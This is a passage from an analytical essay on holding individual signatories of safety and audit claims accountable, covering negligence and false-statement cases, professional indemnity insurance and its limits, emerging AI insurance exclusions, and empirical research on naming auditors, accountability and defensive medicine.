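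The majority relied on a 1989 House of Lords ruling that a lender's valuer owes a duty to the buyer of an ordinary home. The valuer knows that the buyer will probably rely on the valuation instead of paying for another. Cardozo's worry about indeterminate liability doesn't arise, because there is one house, one buyer and a known price. The majority thought the duty fell on the professional who did the valuation, even if they were an employee. The dissenting judge, Lord Justice Aldous, thought Babb had never personally taken on responsibility to Merrett.

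Canada's Supreme Court had taken a view closer to his in *Edgeworth Construction v. N.D. Lea & Associates* (1993). A contractor lost money building a road in British Columbia and blamed mistakes in the engineers' drawings. The court allowed it to sue the engineering firm but not the individual engineers, whose only connection with the contractor was that they had sealed the drawings. It treated a seal as evidence that a qualified engineer had prepared a drawing, not as a guarantee to everyone who used it.

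Both disputes were about money. An employee whose carelessness causes a physical injury is ordinarily personally liable alongside the employer, although claimants seldom try to collect from the employee. Signatories therefore have the most reason to worry about a damages claim when their employer is small, uninsured or likely to close before a defect appears.

### Criminal charges for carelessness

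Prosecutors rarely charge an expert over an honest but mistaken sign-off. In most English-speaking countries, they would have to prove much worse carelessness than a claimant must prove to win damages, and prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

The engineer Robert Wood faced such a charge in Canada. The rooftop car park of the Algo Centre Mall in Elliot Lake, Ontario, had leaked for decades, and water and road salt had corroded the steel beneath it. In April 2012 Wood inspected the building and reported that it was structurally sound. On 23 June part of the roof fell into the mall and killed two women.

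Wood admitted at a public inquiry that, after a colleague signed the report, he had removed material about the leaks at the owner's request. In 2014 prosecutors charged him with criminal negligence causing death and bodily harm. To convict him, the judge had to find that he had shown wanton or reckless disregard for people's lives, which Canadian courts take to mean a marked and substantial departure from what a reasonable person would have done. The judge criticised Wood's work but was not satisfied that it amounted to such a departure, and acquitted him in June 2017.

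Prosecutors can win cases against careless experts, though their task is easier when the expert has lied. According to the legal news site Mondaq, a Greek judge found the technical director of the Hellenic Register of Shipping, a classification society, guilty of negligence after the *Iron Antonis* sank in 1994 with all 24 crew. Prosecutors have also charged experts after the L'Aquila earthquake in Italy and the Brumadinho dam collapse in Brazil.

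### Criminal charges for dishonesty

Andrew Siemaszko was an engineer at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio owned by FirstEnergy. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) became worried about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lids of reactors like the one at Davis-Besse, and wanted plants at high risk to inspect them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a shutdown already planned for the following spring, and told the NRC that earlier inspections had found no sign of the problem. Siemaszko helped prepare these answers, which did not make clear that boric acid deposits had hidden much of the lid from the inspectors.

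The NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. The next month, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the lid's thick steel. Only a lining about a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure water inside.

Deceiving a federal agency is a crime even if nobody is hurt, and nobody was in this case. In 2008 a jury convicted Siemaszko on three of five counts of concealing information and making false statements. He received three years' probation and a $4,500 fine. His supporters called him a scapegoat and pointed out that he had pressed FirstEnergy to clean the lid. The company had already agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

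Two people died after Wood's report, yet he was acquitted, while Siemaszko was convicted over statements that led to no injuries. The outcomes differed because prosecutors had charged Wood with carelessness, which depends on how bad someone's judgment was, and Siemaszko with dishonesty, which depends on what he knew when he made the statements. Internal emails and inspection videos can help show what someone knew. Because a false-statement charge depends on that knowledge, an engineer who honestly reports "I could see only half of the lid, and I think the reactor is safe" is unlikely to be convicted of one, even if the opinion turns out to be badly wrong.

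It can be hard to tell whether someone knew a statement was false. Another jury had convicted David Geisen, a manager at Davis-Besse, over the same answers to the NRC. The NRC had also banned him from working in the nuclear industry for five years. When he challenged the ban, the agency's own hearing board cancelled it because the majority did not think the evidence showed that he had known the answers were false. The two decisions did not strictly contradict each other, because the jury had been allowed to convict him if he had deliberately avoided learning the truth. But the jury and the board had formed very different views of his honesty from much the same evidence. Mark Forkner's jury faced a similar question about the 737 MAX and acquitted him.

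### Proving the standard of care

Most disputes over a sign-off are about carelessness, so they require evidence of what a careful professional would have done. Each side usually calls an expert witness from the signatory's field. The experts describe normal practice at the time and refer to published codes, regulators' guidance and the firm's own procedures.

Following normal practice is a good but incomplete defence. In England, under the *Bolam* case of 1957, a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of colleagues would have done the same, even if others disagree. Since 1997, judges have been able to reject a common practice that has no logical basis. American courts were willing to do this earlier. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held that tugboats should have carried working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tug owners supplied them.

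Touche's accountants also relied on normal practice. They had checked a sample of about 200 invoices, which was standard, but they did not claim that it included any of the 17 invoices for the fictitious sales. Cardozo thought sampling was probably adequate for ordinary entries, but here someone had added a huge sum to the ledger by hand, and the accountants' employee had seen it. Once an expert has a specific reason for suspicion, the usual checks may not be enough.

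A written standard makes carelessness much easier to prove. In 1991 the boxer Michael Watson suffered a brain haemorrhage in a title fight in London. He waited seven minutes for a doctor to examine him and nearly half an hour to reach a hospital that could operate. He sued the British Boxing Board of Control, which set the medical rules for fights. The board said nobody had advised it to provide resuscitation at the ringside. But a medical protocol for such injuries had been standard since at least 1980, according to Casemine's *Watson & British Boxing Board Of Control Ltd & Anor*. The Court of Appeal upheld the finding that the board should have followed it.

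There was no such protocol in the Bangladesh case, because standard water tests at the time did not include arsenic. The judges in *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* thought that even if the geologists had owed a duty, it would have been very hard to prove them negligent for not questioning "the current orthodoxy". A whole profession can therefore overlook a danger without any of its members falling below the standard of care.

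The problem is worse in a field that has no accepted practice. If ten competent people would test a new system in ten different ways, each side can find an expert who would have done what it says was right. A court can then weigh costs against risks. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947, under which it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose a $10,000 test would prevent an accident costing $50 million. If the chance of the accident is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $50,000 and skipping the test is careless, but at one in 10,000 the expected loss is $5,000 and skipping it is reasonable.

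Failure records help bridge engineers choose between those two figures. In a new field, nobody may be able to say which is closer to the truth. By the time of the trial, everyone also knows that the accident happened. Cardozo warned of "the wisdom that is born after the event", which makes ignored warnings look more obvious than they were. A jury that has just heard about a disaster will find it hard to believe that the chance of it was one in 10,000.

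Experts who judge frontier AI models have not settled which hazards to test for or how thoroughly. Anyone proposing a law of AI malpractice would have to supply a standard or wait for one to develop. Until there is one, a claimant would find it easier to prove that a signatory ignored the developer's written procedures than that the procedures were inadequate. That gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less in writing, which would make its safety claims harder for outsiders to check.

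## Who pays when a signatory is wrong

When a court holds an engineer liable for a bad sign-off, an employer or insurer usually pays the damages, and a contract may have capped the sum in advance. Having someone else pay helps victims, who need to sue somebody with money, but it weakens the threat that is supposed to make signatories careful.

### Employers and indemnities

Most legal systems make employers liable for their employees' carelessness at work, even if the employers hired and supervised them well. The victim can collect the damages only once. Clients usually aren't liable for an independent consultant's mistakes, so a consultant may have only an insurer to rely on.

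An employer that has paid could in theory recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), an English case, a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer paid the father, and the House of Lords let it reclaim the money from the son. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or committed deliberate misconduct.

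Many employers also promise their staff an indemnity. In California, where several of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, the Labor Code requires one. An employer must cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their job, and employees cannot waive this right. If California made engineers personally liable for careless safety claims and changed nothing else, their employers would probably still have to pay.

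Economists showed around 1990 that it may not matter whether the law penalises a company or its staff, because the two can shift the cost between them through pay and indemnities. This holds only if both can afford the penalty, since an indemnity from a bankrupt employer is worthless. Babb, the English surveyor, had to pay damages for his faulty valuation himself after his employer's firm failed.

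### A cap that did not protect the individual

Companies often cap their liability in the contract with the client, but Gerhardt Witt, a Florida geologist, found that the cap might not protect the person who did the work.

La Gorce Country Club wanted to treat water for its golf course by reverse osmosis. It hired Witt's company as a consultant and ITT Industries to design and build the plant. The plant deteriorated over fourteen months and then failed completely. The contracts capped the liability of Witt's company at its total fee or the value of the approved work, whichever was greater. A trial judge found both Witt and his company negligent but applied the cap only to the company, and held Witt personally liable for more than $4 million.

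In *Witt v. La Gorce Country Club, Inc* (2010), a Florida appeal court upheld the judgment against Witt, a geologist. He had not signed the contracts as an individual, but the court said that a cap on liability could not have protected him even if it had mentioned him. A state statute made geologists personally liable for their own negligence, even when they practised through a company. The court also relied on *Moransais v. Heathman* (1999), in which Florida's Supreme Court let a home buyer sue the two engineers who inspected the house, although the contract was with their firm. The appeal court inferred that a professional negligence claim exists independently of the contract, so the contract cannot limit it.

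Witt also asked the court to assign part of the fault to ITT. The court refused because nobody had established ITT's fault at the trial, and Witt seemed to have made the request only after the final judgment. The club's claims against ITT for fraud and unfair trade practices also failed.

The reasoning in *Moransais* makes sense for a home buyer, who relies on an expert's judgment and may be unable to negotiate. It is less convincing for a country club that had agreed in writing how to divide the risks of a large project. The ruling let the club avoid that agreement. In *Personal Exposure for Florida Professionals*, the law firm Marshall Dennehey advised everyone "from architects to attorneys" to ask whether their insurance was adequate.

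Florida's legislature changed the rule in 2013. Ramsey and Starr (2013), in *Law Permits Businesses Providing Professional Services to Limit the Liability*, told clients that the new law would affect anyone doing business with the state's design professionals. Under the Florida Statutes' *Design professionals; contractual limitation on liability* (2023), an employee or agent of a firm is not individually liable for negligence if five conditions hold:

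- The firm made the contract with the claimant, or with someone else for the claimant's benefit.
- The contract does not name the individual as a party.
- It states prominently that the individual may not be held liable, in capitals at least five points larger than the rest of the text.
- The firm maintains any professional liability insurance that the contract requires.
- The loss is purely economic and does not extend to personal injury or to property outside the contract.

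A contract written this way would probably have protected Witt. The insurance condition protects clients less than it seems to, because a client who forgets to require insurance may be left with an uninsured firm and nobody else to sue. The last condition sensibly limits the engineer's protection. A town that buys a footbridge can read the clause in large capitals and negotiate, but a pedestrian who falls through the deck never saw the contract and can still sue the engineer.

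### How a professional indemnity policy works

Professional indemnity insurance, which American insurers often call errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, generally pays claims for negligent work and the cost of defending them.

Professional liability insurance is usually "claims-made", meaning that the policy in force when the claim arrives is the one that pays. If an engineer signs for a footbridge in 2020, the deck cracks in 2027 and the town sues in 2028, the claim falls under the 2028 policy, so the engineer needs to have kept renewing. The insurer may refuse to pay if the engineer knew about the crack when buying that policy and did not mention it. Some policies also exclude work done before a specified date.

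This arrangement lets insurers reconsider the risk every year. After a disaster, they can raise prices or stop offering cover, even for work that engineers signed years earlier. A signatory in a new field therefore signs without knowing what cover insurers will sell a decade later.

Every policy has a limit, such as $10 million for each claim or for all claims in a year. In many American policies, legal costs come out of the same limit, so a long defence leaves less for the victims. The engineer or firm also pays the first part of each claim.

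Insurers exclude fraud and other deliberate wrongdoing. They often pay for the defence until a court finds that the signatory was dishonest, and they usually continue to cover colleagues who knew nothing about the dishonesty. The exclusion stops people from insuring their own fraud, but it can leave the victims of the worst conduct with no insurance to claim on.

Policies also commonly exclude promises that go beyond the ordinary standard of care. An engineer who guarantees that a bridge is safe may take on a liability that the insurer won't cover. Certifying "reasonable professional skill and care", as on Bristol's form, avoids this. Insurers therefore influence what signatories are willing to write. If a regulator demanded an unqualified statement that an AI model is safe, the expert who signed it might not be insured for that statement.

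Engineers can also face claims after they retire. In England, someone who discovers a hidden defect may be able to sue for up to fifteen years after the careless work. Retiring consultants can buy "run-off" cover, which pays later claims over past work. Former employees generally depend on their old firm to keep renewing its policy, which it can't do once it has closed.

A liability insurer may pay for a lawyer at a disciplinary hearing, but the signatory still bears any loss of licence or reputation, and any prison sentence. Pilots can insure against losing their licence through illness, but no insurer would sensibly cover losing it through incompetence. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that people also cannot buy liability insurance against criminal fines and certain civil penalties.

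### The judgment-proof problem

Damages deter people only up to the amount they can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident the same as one that causes $30,000 of harm, because they lose everything they own either way.

The gap is far larger when a signatory's mistake could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a bad sign-off has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and the signatory owns $2 million.

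| | If the harm occurs | Multiplied by the 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to victims | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Uninsured signatory's own loss | $2 million | $20,000 |
| Most that victims could recover from a signatory with a $10 million policy | $12 million | $120,000 |

Even with the insurance policy, the victims would recover at most 1.2 per cent of their losses from the signatory. An uninsured signatory's expected loss is 0.2 per cent of the expected harm.

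Shavell models the effect on behaviour. Let *x* be the cost of the care someone takes, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, *h* the harm, and *y* the person's assets. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)h*. If *y* is less than *h*, a strictly liable person will instead minimise *x + p(x)y*, so they will take too little care, and the poorer they are, the less they will take.

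For example, an extra test might cost the signatory $15,000 in time and effort and halve the risk to 0.5 per cent. The test would be worth doing, because it would reduce the expected harm by $5 million. But under strict liability, it would save the signatory only 0.5 per cent of $2 million, or $10,000, so a signatory who cared only about money would skip it.

Negligence gives the signatory a stronger reason to run the test. If a court would accept the test as sufficient care, running it removes the signatory's whole expected liability of $20,000, which is more than the test costs. Shavell shows that people with limited assets will therefore sometimes take proper care under negligence when they would not under strict liability. But a $50,000 test would still not be worthwhile for the signatory. The advantage also depends on knowing what the court will accept. In a field without a settled standard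 of care, such as frontier AI, the signatory might pay for the test and be liable anyway.

### Whether insurance restores the incentive

A signatory has little reason to buy insurance against such a disaster. At a 1 per cent risk, the fair price of a $10 million policy for this one event would be $100,000, which is five times the signatory's expected loss without insurance. Even with the policy, $988 million of the harm would remain unpaid after the signatory had lost everything. In practice, American claimants often settle for what the insurance will pay and leave personal savings alone. Professionals buy insurance mostly because they face smaller claims or because clients insist.

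A legislature could make insurance compulsory. In his 1986 paper, Shavell found that this makes people more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are and set premiums accordingly. If a $15,000 extra test halved the premium from $100,000 to $50,000, the signatory would save $35,000 overall. But if insurers cannot tell who ran the test, everyone pays the same premium, and careless signatories have less to lose from any claim that the policy covers in full.

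Another option is to let people sign only if they have enough money to pay for a mistake. Shavell's 2005 paper shows that such a rule can keep out people whose work is worth its risks, and that the best minimum wealth requirement is always lower than the possible harm. No salaried expert could meet a $1 billion requirement, and wealth doesn't show whether someone can judge safety.

Making the employer liable works better than making the signatory personally liable, provided the employer has substantial assets and can control the signatory's work. A frontier developer meets both conditions. It also decides how much testing to pay for and when to release a model, decisions the signatory often cannot make. These are good reasons not to rely on personal damages for catastrophic risks, though even a large developer could not pay for the worst outcomes.

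Supporters of personal liability can reply that signatories also fear losing their careers. If a ruined career would cost the signatory another $3 million in future earnings, the expected loss rises from $20,000 to $50,000, which is still only half a per cent of the expected harm.

But the threat only has to outweigh the burden of the precaution, not match the harm, and many precautions that a signatory can take alone require little effort. QinetiQ's staff endorsed the Nimrod safety case without reading BAE's reports, which they could have read in days. The risk of losing $50,000 is ample reason to do that reading, but a much weaker reason to demand a six-month delay when doing so might mean losing a promotion or a job.

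Prison is a stronger threat for someone with few assets. Shavell lists it among the possible remedies, although he notes that it is costly for society. But an honest signatory is unlikely to go to prison, because prosecutors seldom win cases over carelessness alone.

### What insurers will cover for AI

Until recently, many business insurance policies covered losses caused by AI without mentioning it. For example, a technology company's policy might pay for a software error whether or not AI caused it, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurers call this "silent AI" and have begun to replace it with explicit terms, mostly exclusions.

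In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes descriptions of three of them from Verisk, ISO's parent company. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes libel. The third applies to injury and damage from a company's products and completed work.

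All three apply to general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. They do not change professional indemnity policies, but Lucas (2026) reported in November that AI exclusions were spreading through professional policies as well (*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*).

Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the insurers that asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from general liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The news site The Information reported in April 2026 that regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Insurers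 might not use the exclusions that regulators approve, and Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reported in September that most insurers' policy wordings still did not mention AI.

Insurance brokers have objected to the broadest AI exclusions. John Doyle, who runs the broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" and said there had been very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns its money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in keeping policies broad. But a colleague of Doyle's made the good point that it will often be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. If an engineer seals a footbridge design that an AI tool helped to produce, and the deck later fails, the insurer and the engineer could argue for years about whether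 the loss arose out of AI.

Some insurers do sell cover for AI. CSIS reports that CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and that Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool for screening mortgages after evaluating the tool. Underwriters at Beazley ask applicants how they govern their use of AI. Shavell expects insurance to improve care when the insurer looks at what the customer does before setting the terms, and these arrangements resemble that case. But such specialist cover is limited to $25 million to $50 million per customer.

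Frontier developers need far more cover than that. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million, according to CSIS. Anthropic disclosed in its share-sale prospectus that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for harm from AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) adds that the company's insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic also disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which would normally protect an executive who signed a safety claim.

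Catastrophes are a harder problem than copyright. One AI insurer estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. $300 million would cover 0.3 per cent of that speculative figure. The United States dealt with a similar gap in nuclear power by capping the industry's liability at the insurance available to it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the cap does not limit the actual harm. CSIS proposes a layered federal scheme for AI, based on the nuclear model, to absorb losses that private insurers cannot.

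CSIS considers lack of information the most basic obstacle, because insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. It wants governments to license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check, which would give insurers something like a fire inspector's report on a building.

The verifiers would then need their own insurance. A bridge engineer whose policy excludes AI is still covered for work that doesn't involve it, but a broad AI exclusion could remove cover for everything an AI verifier does. The verifier could ask the developer for an indemnity instead, but it would then depend on the company it was judging to protect it if it made a mistake. A legislature could also give verifiers immunity, in which case neither they nor an insurer would pay for a careless report.

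## Whether signing improves the judgment

Employers and insurers pay most damages, so much of the benefit of personal sign-off would have to come from signatories' concern for their reputations and careers. The closest real-world test is in auditing, where several countries have begun naming the individual responsible for each audit while leaving most other rules unchanged.

### Naming the auditor

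An audit partner is the senior accountant who leads the audit of a company's accounts. British partners used to sign only their firm's name on the audit report, but the Companies Act required them to sign their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British audits before and after the signature requirement. Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so they looked for signs that companies had manipulated their accounts. One such sign is abnormal accruals, the part of a company's profit that comes from accounting estimates instead of cash and that a statistical model does not predict. In the first year of signatures, abnormal accruals fell, fewer companies just managed to reach an earnings target, and auditors expressed reservations more often. Audit fees also rose.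 Carcello and Li generally found the same improvement when they compared British companies with similar ones in the United States and Europe.

The United States adopted a weaker rule. Since 31 January 2017, audit firms have had to name the partner on a separate form, which the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator, publishes on its website. Firms can submit the form up to 35 days after the company files the audit report, and the partner still signs only the firm's name. In *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (2019), Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash found that in the first year audits improved, finished sooner and cost more.

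But audits might have improved that year anyway. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) checked this in *What's in a Name?*, using samples of 2,203 to 3,226 companies. (Li also worked on the British paper.) A comparison with the previous year again suggested that some aspects of audit quality had improved. They then compared these companies with two groups for which the rule should have changed little. The first group had already identified their audit partners at shareholder meetings, and the second had received their audit reports just before the rule began. Naming the partner made no significant difference on eight of nine measures of quality. On the ninth, companies reported bad news in their earnings sooner. Fees rose by about 4 per cent relative to the first group but not measurably relative to the second.

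The gap between the two countries is unlikely to be the result of a study too small to detect a real effect. In Britain, abnormal accruals fell by 4.1 per cent of total assets relative to the comparison companies. In the American comparison with companies that had already named their partners, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.9 per cent of total assets to a rise of 1.4 per cent. If naming partners helped American audits, the effect was probably much smaller than the one measured in Britain.

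### Why the British and American results differ

Cunningham and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. A name on a separate form may feel like less of a commitment than a signature on the report. American partners already faced lawsuits and PCAOB inspections, so they may have been about as careful as accountability could make them. The benefits might also take longer than a year to appear.

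Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois (2024), in *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality*, could test these explanations because Canada introduced three ways of identifying partners over ten years. Auditors in Quebec had to put their personal permit number on reports from December 2008. Auditors of Canadian companies also listed in the United States later had to file the American form. Finally, auditors of the remaining companies had to name the partner in the report itself. The researchers checked eight measures of quality for each change, and again over a longer period for the permit numbers. Only three of the 32 results showed significant improvement. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce one or two significant results.

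Canadian auditors face less litigation and lighter oversight than American ones, so they should have had more room to improve. The Canadian results therefore count against all three explanations. Something else may have improved British audits in 2009; Bédard and colleagues point out that the financial crisis and other parts of the Companies Act could have affected the results. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) found no substantial change in quality when the Netherlands introduced signatures. The studies suggest that naming an auditor has at most a small effect on the audit, and that the British result probably overstates it.

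Investors do pay attention to the names of audit partners. When a company has to correct its published accounts, that suggests its auditor missed something. Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson report in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) that after such corrections, the share prices of the same partner's other clients did 0.86 percentage points worse than those of other companies the news affected. A bad audit can therefore damage a partner's reputation with investors. The researchers argue that the benefits of naming partners emerge slowly, as people learn more about each one. But the share prices show only that investors use the names, and partners may not have become more careful because they are named.

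Some partners seem to have protected themselves instead. Auditors must warn readers if they seriously doubt that a company can stay in business. Abbott, Boland and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting*, found that auditors issued more of these warnings after the American rule, and that more of them were false alarms. A warning protects the partner if the company fails, but it can also push the company towards failure by frightening its lenders. Naming one partner may also weaken the other partners' incentive to monitor that partner's work, as Basu and Shekhar (2021) argue from a theoretical model in *What's in a Name?*

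These studies concern reputation more than liability. A change in British law offers a rough test of liability. Until 2001, partners in an audit firm could lose their own savings over a colleague's negligence. The law then let firms become limited liability partnerships, which protect partners who were not at fault. Audits do not seem to have become worse at the firms that switched. However, careless partners remained liable for their own mistakes, so this is little evidence of what would happen if a signatory had nothing to lose.

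### The act of signing

In 2009 the PCAOB considered making partners sign the audit report, partly because it thought that "the act of signing itself" might make them feel more accountable. There is some laboratory evidence for this. In *The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality* (2019), participants in a simulated audit market misreported less when their identity was disclosed, and less still when they also had to sign. The effect came mainly from participants more sensitive to social norms. But a simulated market has no insurers, inspectors or colleagues checking the file, so it leaves out most of what already influences a real auditor.

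The best-known evidence about signatures has been discredited. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported in *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. In one experiment, 101 people could earn extra money by overstating how many puzzles they had solved. Of those who signed at the top, 37 per cent cheated, compared with 79 per cent of those who signed at the bottom. In the paper's data on 13,488 car insurance policies, customers who signed at the top appeared to report about 10 per cent more mileage, even though higher mileage can raise the premium. Several government agencies moved the signature line on their forms.

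In 2020 the original researchers and two colleagues reported that they could not replicate the result. They found no effect in five variations on the experiment with 4,559 people, or in a direct repeat of the puzzle task with 1,235. The following year, the research blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. The supposed mileages were spread evenly between zero and 50,000, whereas most real drivers cover a moderate distance and very few cover a very long one. The journal retracted the original paper in September 2021.

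The retraction removes the best-known reason to think that a small change to a certificate would make its signatory more honest. It does not prove that signatures are useless, because the paper was mainly about where people sign and about small lies on forms, not about how carefully an expert examines a design.

### When accountability makes people think harder

Psychologists have also run many experiments in which people must justify a judgment to others. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) and concluded that the effect depends heavily on the audience and the timing. People think more self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, is interested in how people reached their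 conclusion and has a legitimate reason to ask.

The timing and the audience matter because people look for the easiest way to defend themselves. If they know what the audience thinks, they can agree with it. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for arguments that they were right. If they have not committed themselves and don't know the audience's views, they have to anticipate all kinds of objections, which Tetlock calls "preemptive self-criticism". In an interview with Government Executive (2017), he said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

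Many signatories work under the wrong conditions for signing to improve their judgment. An assessor whose client wants to open a railway line next month knows what the client hopes to hear. An engineer who has already signed for the previous version of a design has a position to defend. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advert. Being accountable sometimes led them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

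A regulator could improve the conditions by telling signatories at the start of a project that an independent expert, whose identity they don't know, may question them about it. This would cost little and follow the research more closely than a larger fine would.

### Judging the process or the result

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared people who would have to explain their method with people who would be judged on their results. Participants estimated how likely other people were to hold certain attitudes. Those who had to explain their method gave better-calibrated estimates, meaning that the things they called 70 per cent likely were true closer to 70 per cent of the time. The researchers compared judging people on results to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, because people learn that they should be accurate but not how. However, having to explain a method also led people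 to use irrelevant information more often.

Later experiments have made the case for process accountability less clear. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that it helped with fairly simple tasks but not with more complex ones. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, ran two experiments, with 144 and 110 participants, in which people estimated how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as leg length. Those who had to explain a random selection of their answers were no more accurate than the others and used much the same strategies, but they were less confident in the answers they had to explain.

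Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer experiment, in which 1,850 people forecast world events for ten months, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly chose whether to judge people on their accuracy, their reasoning or both. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. Someone who says an event is 75 per cent likely scores 0.125 if it happens.

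| What forecasters answered for | Average Brier score of the group's combined forecasts (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Accuracy and reasoning | 0.30 |
| Reasoning | 0.33 |

The gap between the first and last groups is small but statistically significant, and it grew over time. A separate group who were not held accountable scored 0.41, but this is a weak comparison because the researchers did not randomly assign people to it from the main pool and gave them no feedback. The one clear advantage of judging people on their reasoning was that their written explanations did more to improve other people's forecasts.

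This experiment is a reason to be wary of judging signatories only on their process. But the people held accountable for accuracy received a new score about three times a month, so they could learn which methods worked. A bridge engineer gets no such feedback, so judging people on outcomes is less promising for rare disasters than for forecasts. It could work for smaller predictions within a safety case, such as how often a safeguard will fail in its first month of use.

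The laboratory results may also overstate the benefits of process accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that participants in most experiments did not know which methods their questioners would approve of, so they had to think broadly. Employees usually do know the approved method, and can follow it even when it is inadequate. The comparison may also have been uneven, because people who answered for their process often got an interview, which could signal respect, while some of those who answered for results got only a cash bonus. A regulator who wants the benefits seen in the laboratory would therefore have to ask open questions about a signatory's reasoning, since a checklist would mostly test whether the signatory had followed it.

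### Defensive medicine

Doctors have worked under the threat of personal lawsuits for much longer than most signatories have. Defensive medicine means giving or withholding treatment mainly to avoid being sued.

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied elderly Americans treated in hospital for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. During this period, some states passed laws that directly reduced what patients could win from doctors, for example by capping damages. In those states, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5 to 9 per cent relative to other states, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Fear of lawsuits had therefore probably led doctors to provide care of little value.

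*Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (Studdert and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey of specialists in Pennsylvania during an insurance crisis, which received 824 replies, a response rate of 65 per cent. Of the doctors who replied, 93 per cent said they practised defensive medicine, and 42 per cent had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for instance by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients with complicated problems. Among the defensive doctors who described their most recent defensive act, 43 per cent reported using clinically unnecessary scans. Doctors who were campaigning for lower premiums had a reason to exaggerate, so these figures are better evidence of what defensive doctors do than of how often they do it.

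Newer estimates of the size of the effect differ. In *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine, Revisited*, Paik, Black and Hyman (2017) studied nine states that capped damages between 2002 and 2005. They found no significant change in Medicare's hospital spending, and a rise of about 4 per cent in its spending on doctors' services and other outpatient care. They also re-examined the caps of the 1980s and found no fall in spending.

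*Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compares American service members on active duty, who could not sue over treatment in military hospitals, with their families, who could. Treating patients who could not sue cost about 5 per cent less, and Frakes and Gruber detected no harm to them. This is probably the best evidence that defensive medicine is real, since the same hospitals treated both groups, though 5 per cent is much less than the surveys might lead one to expect.

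The threat of lawsuits may also prevent some mistakes. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common in five states after they capped damages in the 2000s. Liability can make doctors both more careful and more wasteful, and which effect is larger may depend on whether the mistake is easy to avoid.

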